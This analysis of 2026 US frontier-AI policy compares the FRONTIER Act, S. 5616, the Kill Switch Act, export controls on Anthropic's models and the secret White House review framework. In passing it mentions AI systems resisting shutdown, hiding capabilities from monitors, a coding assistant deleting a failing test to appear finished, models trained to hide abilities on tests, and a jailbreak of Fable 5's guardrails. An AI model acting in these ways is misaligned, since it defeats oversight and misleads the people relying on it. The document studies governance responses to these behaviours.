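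There may also be too few assessors. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) states that "no healthy IVO market exists today". The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by not starting its one-year period until the first IVO is licensed. But that IVO might have room for only one client, and the period would still start for every very large developer. If no other IVO were licensed by the end of the year, all but one of the developers would be in breach through no fault of their own. IVOs can subcontract specialized work, which would help, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market's capacity and independence (§7). It would be better to start the period only when licensed IVOs have enough capacity for every developer that needs one.

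ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private ones later, if at all:

- In phase one, the government examines every covered developer.
- In phase two, the government and one accredited IVO, chosen by the developer, both examine each area of risk.
- In phase three, two IVOs examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

An area would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that enough accredited capacity existed. Assigning the second IVO addresses the problem of lenient assessors, since a developer that picked a lenient one would still face another it hadn't chosen. The government would also continue to conduct some examinations itself, so that it could repeat private assessors' work.

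The FRONTIER Act has the same assessor judge whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let private examiners help with the first question but would never delegate the second, which it considers a public policy decision. This distinction is convincing because deciding how much risk of mass death to accept for a given benefit isn't a technical question, and a company with two clients is poorly suited to answer it.

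The practical objection to ARI's plan is staffing. The plan would need examiners for at least five areas of risk, a dedicated team to supervise each developer's practices, and hiring powers that a new federal office might not get. ARI expects that the government could keep enough expertise but probably couldn't continuously examine every developer in every area as the number of developers grew.

ARI's plan is stricter than it first looks, because a developer that disagrees with the regulator about whether a safeguard is adequate would have to halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. The developer would bear the burden of that delay, as under an approval law. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could keep selling the model during the dispute.

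The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods nobody has developed. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which requires applicants to submit their methods for approval. That requirement at least forces somebody to develop the methods, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (§8(a)). This power covers every frontier developer, regardless of size, and applies to development and internal use as well as deployment. In that respect it is wider than the approval power in S. 5616, which can't stop a company from running a dangerous model in-house. An order could also be narrow, for example by blocking one feature or one group of customers.

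The Secretary would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides there isn't time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days (§8(e)). The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it (§8(j)).

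To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts (§8(f)). The developer can apply at any point to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days (§8(g)).

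These deadlines mostly favor the developer. Suppose a developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary hasn't decided on the request by day 45. The provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue a final order without that decision or another provisional order on the same facts. Unlike S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act therefore has a clear default: if the Secretary doesn't act in time, the model is no longer restricted. This would be dangerous if a department short of experts missed the deadline in a serious case.

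A judge can block a provisional order only on a claim that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution (§8(k)). A developer that accepted the law but thought the order itself violated its free-speech rights might have to wait for the final order, up to 45 days later. That is nearly as long as the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court rejected for films. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

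Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations carry up to ten years in prison. An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary provides otherwise (§8(d)(3)). This closes S. 5616's loophole for slightly retrained models.

#### What "imminent" means

The power depends on an unclear definition. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk" (§2(13)), and a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the harm can be years away, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would qualify even if nobody was planning an attack.

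On that reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any seriously dangerous model, including one that the developer had finished but not released, which would give the government a power close to S. 5616's veto without that bill's review. The narrower reading, that a disaster must be close, fits the word "imminent" and the heading about emergencies. It also fits §5(p), which requires IVOs to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if a model fails the act's standard "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words would add little if nearly every failing model posed such a risk. A court would probably choose the narrower reading, but the sponsors could avoid litigation over the question by defining imminence in terms of the harm.

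The Secretary also applies a different test from the IVO, because the emergency power doesn't mention benefits. A model could pass its assessment because of its enormous benefits and still face suspension for posing a real and immediate danger. The sponsors may want this, but a developer who received both decisions would understandably be confused.

The technical assessment required before a finding is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The Secretary must prepare it using any relevant methods the Secretary has published (§8(b)(2)), but nothing requires the Secretary to publish any. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary, who should have more expertise, but can ignore the advice.

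### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order them to do so.

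The Secretary could give such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means an AI system:

- interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended
- hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

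This trigger is too narrow because the Secretary couldn't act on even a strong warning until an incident had occurred. It is also too broad, because the last two kinds of incident don't require harm. For example, a coding assistant deleting a failing test to make its work look finished might qualify. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary couldn't reasonably shut down a whole product over that, but the bill has no other limit on minor cases.

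The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a shutdown could continue indefinitely without the Secretary reviewing the facts again. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would compensate innocent parties for losses from an emergency intervention, but neither House bill would.

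#### The incident that the bill might miss

The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "it" means a single model, a new model would have earned nothing the year before and would not be covered until the following January at the earliest. A more sensible reading would count the company's revenue from all its large models. The Secretary must update these definitions by rule and could resolve the ambiguity that way, but the statute itself should resolve it.

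A covered incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside OpenAI's own test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the attack left the test when it reached another company's servers, but the bill shouldn't leave it unclear whether the most famous AI incident of 2026 is covered.

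Critics and supporters disagree mainly about whether a government order would come in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to stop a cyberattack immediately. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports the bill, told Computer Weekly that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their systems when something goes wrong.

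Thierer is probably right about speed, since a company has 15 days to report an incident and a software attack can be over in hours. But his objection applies more to the emergency order than to the requirement to build a working switch, which a company could use itself within minutes. *Reason* also calls the Kill Switch Act a knee-jerk reaction to the OpenAI breach. But the draft is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the sponsors must have had the idea already.

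### Acting before release or after danger appears

ARI would also allow emergency orders but involve a judge much sooner. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic's draft bill is stricter still, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge first.

| | Who orders it | What they must find | How long it lasts | Court review |
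|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Only certain constitutional claims until there is a final order |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | District court in Washington, D.C. |
| Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No expiry date | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days |
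| ARI proposal | Named senior federal officials | Imminent threat, under criteria set by statute | 72 hours unless the government seeks an extension | Court decides whether to extend it |

Bills that rely on private assessors and emergency orders delay releases much less than bills that require approval. If five developers together released 37 models a year and one was dangerous, a mandatory 90-day review would delay all 37, while an emergency order would delay only the dangerous one. If that model ran on the developer's servers, the order could also undo much of the mistake of releasing it, because the company could turn it off.

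An emergency order does little about an open-weight model once its weights are public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on a new model before or at the same time as releasing it (§4(d)), so the government might learn about the model only when it is released. Suppose a developer publishes weights on Monday and researchers find on Wednesday that the model can help novices make a pathogen. The Secretary could issue an order that afternoon, which would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not others who had downloaded the weights on Tuesday.

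The Kill Switch Act is even less suited to open models. It applies to companies that offer access through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only published weights. A company that did both would have to be able to shut its system down, but it couldn't shut down copies running on other people's computers. If the Department of Homeland Security enforced that requirement strictly, the Act could effectively ban such companies from publishing weights.

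The simplest fix would be to require developers to send the government their risk report some weeks before publishing a model's weights, and to keep the emergency power for models that look dangerous. Developers could still launch hosted models immediately. Because the waiting period would apply only to open models, it would raise the free-speech problem again, but 30 days' notice of an irreversible release is much easier to defend than a 90-day wait for all models.

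### Limits on states and other federal officials

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risks (§9). The ban on audit rules includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. The bill would therefore prevent states such as California and New York from passing such approval laws, without creating a federal one.

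Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, although the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing state laws survive. The ban has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish the frameworks that federal law requires. During that year, California's duty to publish a safety plan might be unenforceable. One supporter of the bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, a change that would take one sentence to write into the bill.

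Opponents had attacked the June discussion draft on similar grounds. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to ArcaMax. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development in general for three years. The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

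One decent argument for a single set of rules is that a developer that had to satisfy separate auditors in California, New York and Illinois would spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on safety. To address this, ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy any state requirement that is no stricter, and leave states free to demand more. Trahan's planned rewrite takes the same approach. Her summary dates from November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. It also reported that Lieu was drafting his own testing and auditing bill, also with a federal floor.

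The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk (§8(l)). A developer could sue to block any other action taken on that ground. This restriction is aimed at the kind of informal pressure the administration used in 2026, but officials could avoid it by citing another reason, such as export control or a security risk that falls short of catastrophe.

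## Federal approvals in 2026 without a licensing statute

In June 2026 the executive branch forced one company to take two models offline and asked another to hold back a launch, although Congress had never passed a law requiring approval for AI models. Both delays were much shorter than the 90 days S. 5616 would allow for a review. But officials had published no standard for either company to meet and had no deadline for deciding.

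### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the date under his signature in the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some accounts imply June 1. For example, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates OpenAI's June 2 policy blueprint to the day after the order, but later dates the order to June 2 as well.

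The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access (§3). The Director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model "to other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

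Under the order's wording, if a developer gives a model to selected partners before the public, the 30 days cover only the time before the partners get it. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long the model can stay with partners alone. It also has no test for whether a model is safe enough to release, which makes sense for a voluntary scheme but leaves officials free to invent one.

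Under §3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3, while §5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged and §5(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license under a different law ten days later without violating the order's text.

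### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra guardrails for public use. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

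In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's guardrails. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asks the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It also said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

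CNN reported that the warning came from Amazon (Gold, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He credited the assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one.

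Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards, but this early access didn't protect the company from a reversal days after release. A foreign buyer that has cleared CFIUS, by contrast, can normally rely on the decision.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China. Using one for access to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of authority in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies (50 U.S.C. §4817(b)(1)) and a regulation on foreign military intelligence (15 C.F.R. §744.22(b)).

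The weakest part of this theory is the claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules, and a bill to change that was still pending in Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply, that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program isn't an export, even though an engineer might reconstruct the source code from it. Copying a model through its answers is slower, so it is hard to see why providing those answers should count as an export.

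The military-intelligence regulation also applies only to specific countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. The provision on emerging technologies has its own interagency and public notice process. On June 18, House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's answer was about is-informed letters in general, so it doesn't really settle that question.

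#### What Anthropic could have done about it

The ordinary export rules gave Anthropic some formal options, but not good ones. It could have applied for a license, and the department normally has to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. It could also have appealed to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, but he works for the official who signed the letter and has no fixed deadline for deciding appeals.

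The controls would have been harder to challenge in court than a decision under S. 5616. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule.

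Anthropic complied and negotiated. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that on June 26 Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, having determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for them. For a few days, these organizations could use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more guardrails. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, and the government was worried about who might get around its guardrails.

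Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. He wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter showing that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", although the order had covered only those two models.

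### GPT-5.6 and a request instead of an order

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26. After showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities, it instead released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The public release followed on July 9, 13 days after the limited one.

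Much less is known about how officials reached this decision. The White House made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to Gold's report, but no official publicly named a flaw OpenAI had to fix or a test it had to pass. The government also did not cite a law. Since OpenAI had agreed to the request, it had no order to appeal, and a lawsuit would have lasted far longer than the delay.

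The executive order's 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened OpenAI's 13-day delay, because the whole delay came after trusted partners had the model, and the order sets no limit for that stage.

OpenAI cooperated but called the limited launch a "short-term step" and said this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that extensive safety testing might be a good idea but objected to "the government picking the customers".

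Both companies had asked Congress for something more formal that month. As Khan explains, OpenAI's blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block a model, and the developer could launch if the deadline passed. Eight days later, and two days before it received Lutnick's letter, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. After the letter, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have this power under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

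### The unpublished August framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't reveal the contents or who had seen them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of the Axios report. On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Those companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

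What is publicly known comes mainly from anonymous sources quoted in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open models.
- The government review lasts 30 days, with the model kept in a high-security environment and logs of everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

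Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, so less of the review can happen during development.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. Lutnick was able to have Fable 5 switched off and on again because it ran on Anthropic's servers. He couldn't do that with a model whose weights had been published, so review before release matters most for the models the framework excludes. The administration hasn't explained the exclusion. It may have feared that reviewing American open models would help Chinese ones, or doubted its legal power over published weights.

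Keeping the framework secret also makes it less useful. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concerns that companies that missed the briefings may not volunteer for review because they don't know enough about it. Officials have good reasons to hide the exact cyber tests, since a developer could train a model to hide its abilities on them. But they could publish the deadlines, the risk categories and the name of the person who decides without revealing the test questions.

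#### Requests for the text

On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they criticized an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They argued that customers who feared suddenly losing access to American models would switch to Chinese open-weight ones, and that a rigorous and predictable process would require a statute. The usual competition argument against licensing is that rules would hurt American companies, whereas the senators attributed the harm to a lack of rules.

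In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The text was still secret on October 6, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). No release had come to light by December.

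#### Later models

Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its next major model, for review and found the process "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. Astra is the only later model publicly known to have gone through the process, and the length of its review isn't known. Other developers may have waited for a review without announcing it, or may never have taken part.

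By the autumn the White House was putting more emphasis on the companies' own controls. On September 29, six of them signed an accord promising internal monitoring, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called this "self-policing", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on December 3, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't replace the August framework, and it doesn't require anyone to wait for a government decision.

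### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps amount to a de facto licensing system. He accepts that no single step created one, but says that together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch exactly two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

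Conner mainly fears abuse. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court after trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". He suggests that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers, or give one party's national committee early access before an election, though he has no evidence that either has happened. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

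The administration says that the framework is voluntary, as the executive order states, and that the export controls responded to a particular security risk. On this view, the government was dealing with an emergency in Anthropic's case, while OpenAI was cooperating. Mayer Brown offers a reading that partly supports this account, in which Commerce was only trying to address these models' offensive capabilities and wasn't claiming authority over AI models generally. The scheme is also much narrower than a normal licensing system because it excludes open models and many less advanced developers.

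Kessler made this account harder to believe. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Kessler is in charge of export licenses, so a company that hears this from him has good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

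Conner seems right about June, because Anthropic needed a license in the most literal sense and Lutnick used the word "approve". Whether a licensing system has existed since then depends on what would happen to a leading developer that skipped the review, and no known case has tested that. ARI's claim that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases goes beyond the evidence, since only two cases are publicly documented.

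### What the two cases suggest about a statutory reviewer

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, on a novel reading | None cited | The statute itself |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Not disclosed | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard | Not published | Not published | Insufficiently mitigated risks, judged with rubrics |
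| Delay or time limit | 18 days for Fable 5; no end date set in advance | 13 days; no end date set in advance | 90 days to review, with no express bar on launching meanwhile |
| Explanation to the developer | No specific details in the letter | None published | Required after a refusal |
| Ways to challenge it | General export appeal; limited court review | No order to challenge | Re-review, appeal to the Secretary, probably court review |

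The cases show that officials can approve a frontier model within three weeks of restricting it, with existing staff. Defenders of approval laws can fairly cite them against the claim that government review must take months.

The 18 and 13 days measure the delay to customers, not the time officials spent on the review. The government had helped test Fable 5 for weeks before its launch, and OpenAI had shown officials GPT-5.6 before June 26. A statutory reviewer that began its work only when it received a developer's written notice would need to do some of that work after its review period began.

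These decisions also got an unusual amount of attention. A cabinet secretary dealt personally with a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and every day it was offline made news. An office with nine or ten reviews open at once couldn't give each one that much attention. It would also have to examine biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, whereas the 2026 cases seem to have been mainly about hacking.

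Nobody outside the negotiations knows how the 18 days were split between testing and bargaining, though Anthropic's promises about future models suggest that some of the time went to bargaining. Both cases ended in approval, so they provide no evidence of how long a contested refusal would last. If the government has quietly persuaded other developers to wait longer or drop a model, the record doesn't include those cases.

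A formal process might have kept Fable 5 offline for longer. If S. 5616 had been law, the Under Secretary had refused the model on June 12, and Anthropic had requested a re-review that day, the decision could have come as late as September 10. But the Under Secretary would have had to explain the refusal. If officials had described the jailbreak properly in their first letter, Anthropic could have started fixing or disputing it that evening, and the models might have returned sooner.

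The informal process was also more flexible because both companies could serve selected partners while the public waited. This kept the models available to some organizations defending critical infrastructure. Under S. 5616, an official who wanted to let a power company use Mythos 5 but keep it from the general public might have had to either prohibit the model or allow it for everyone.
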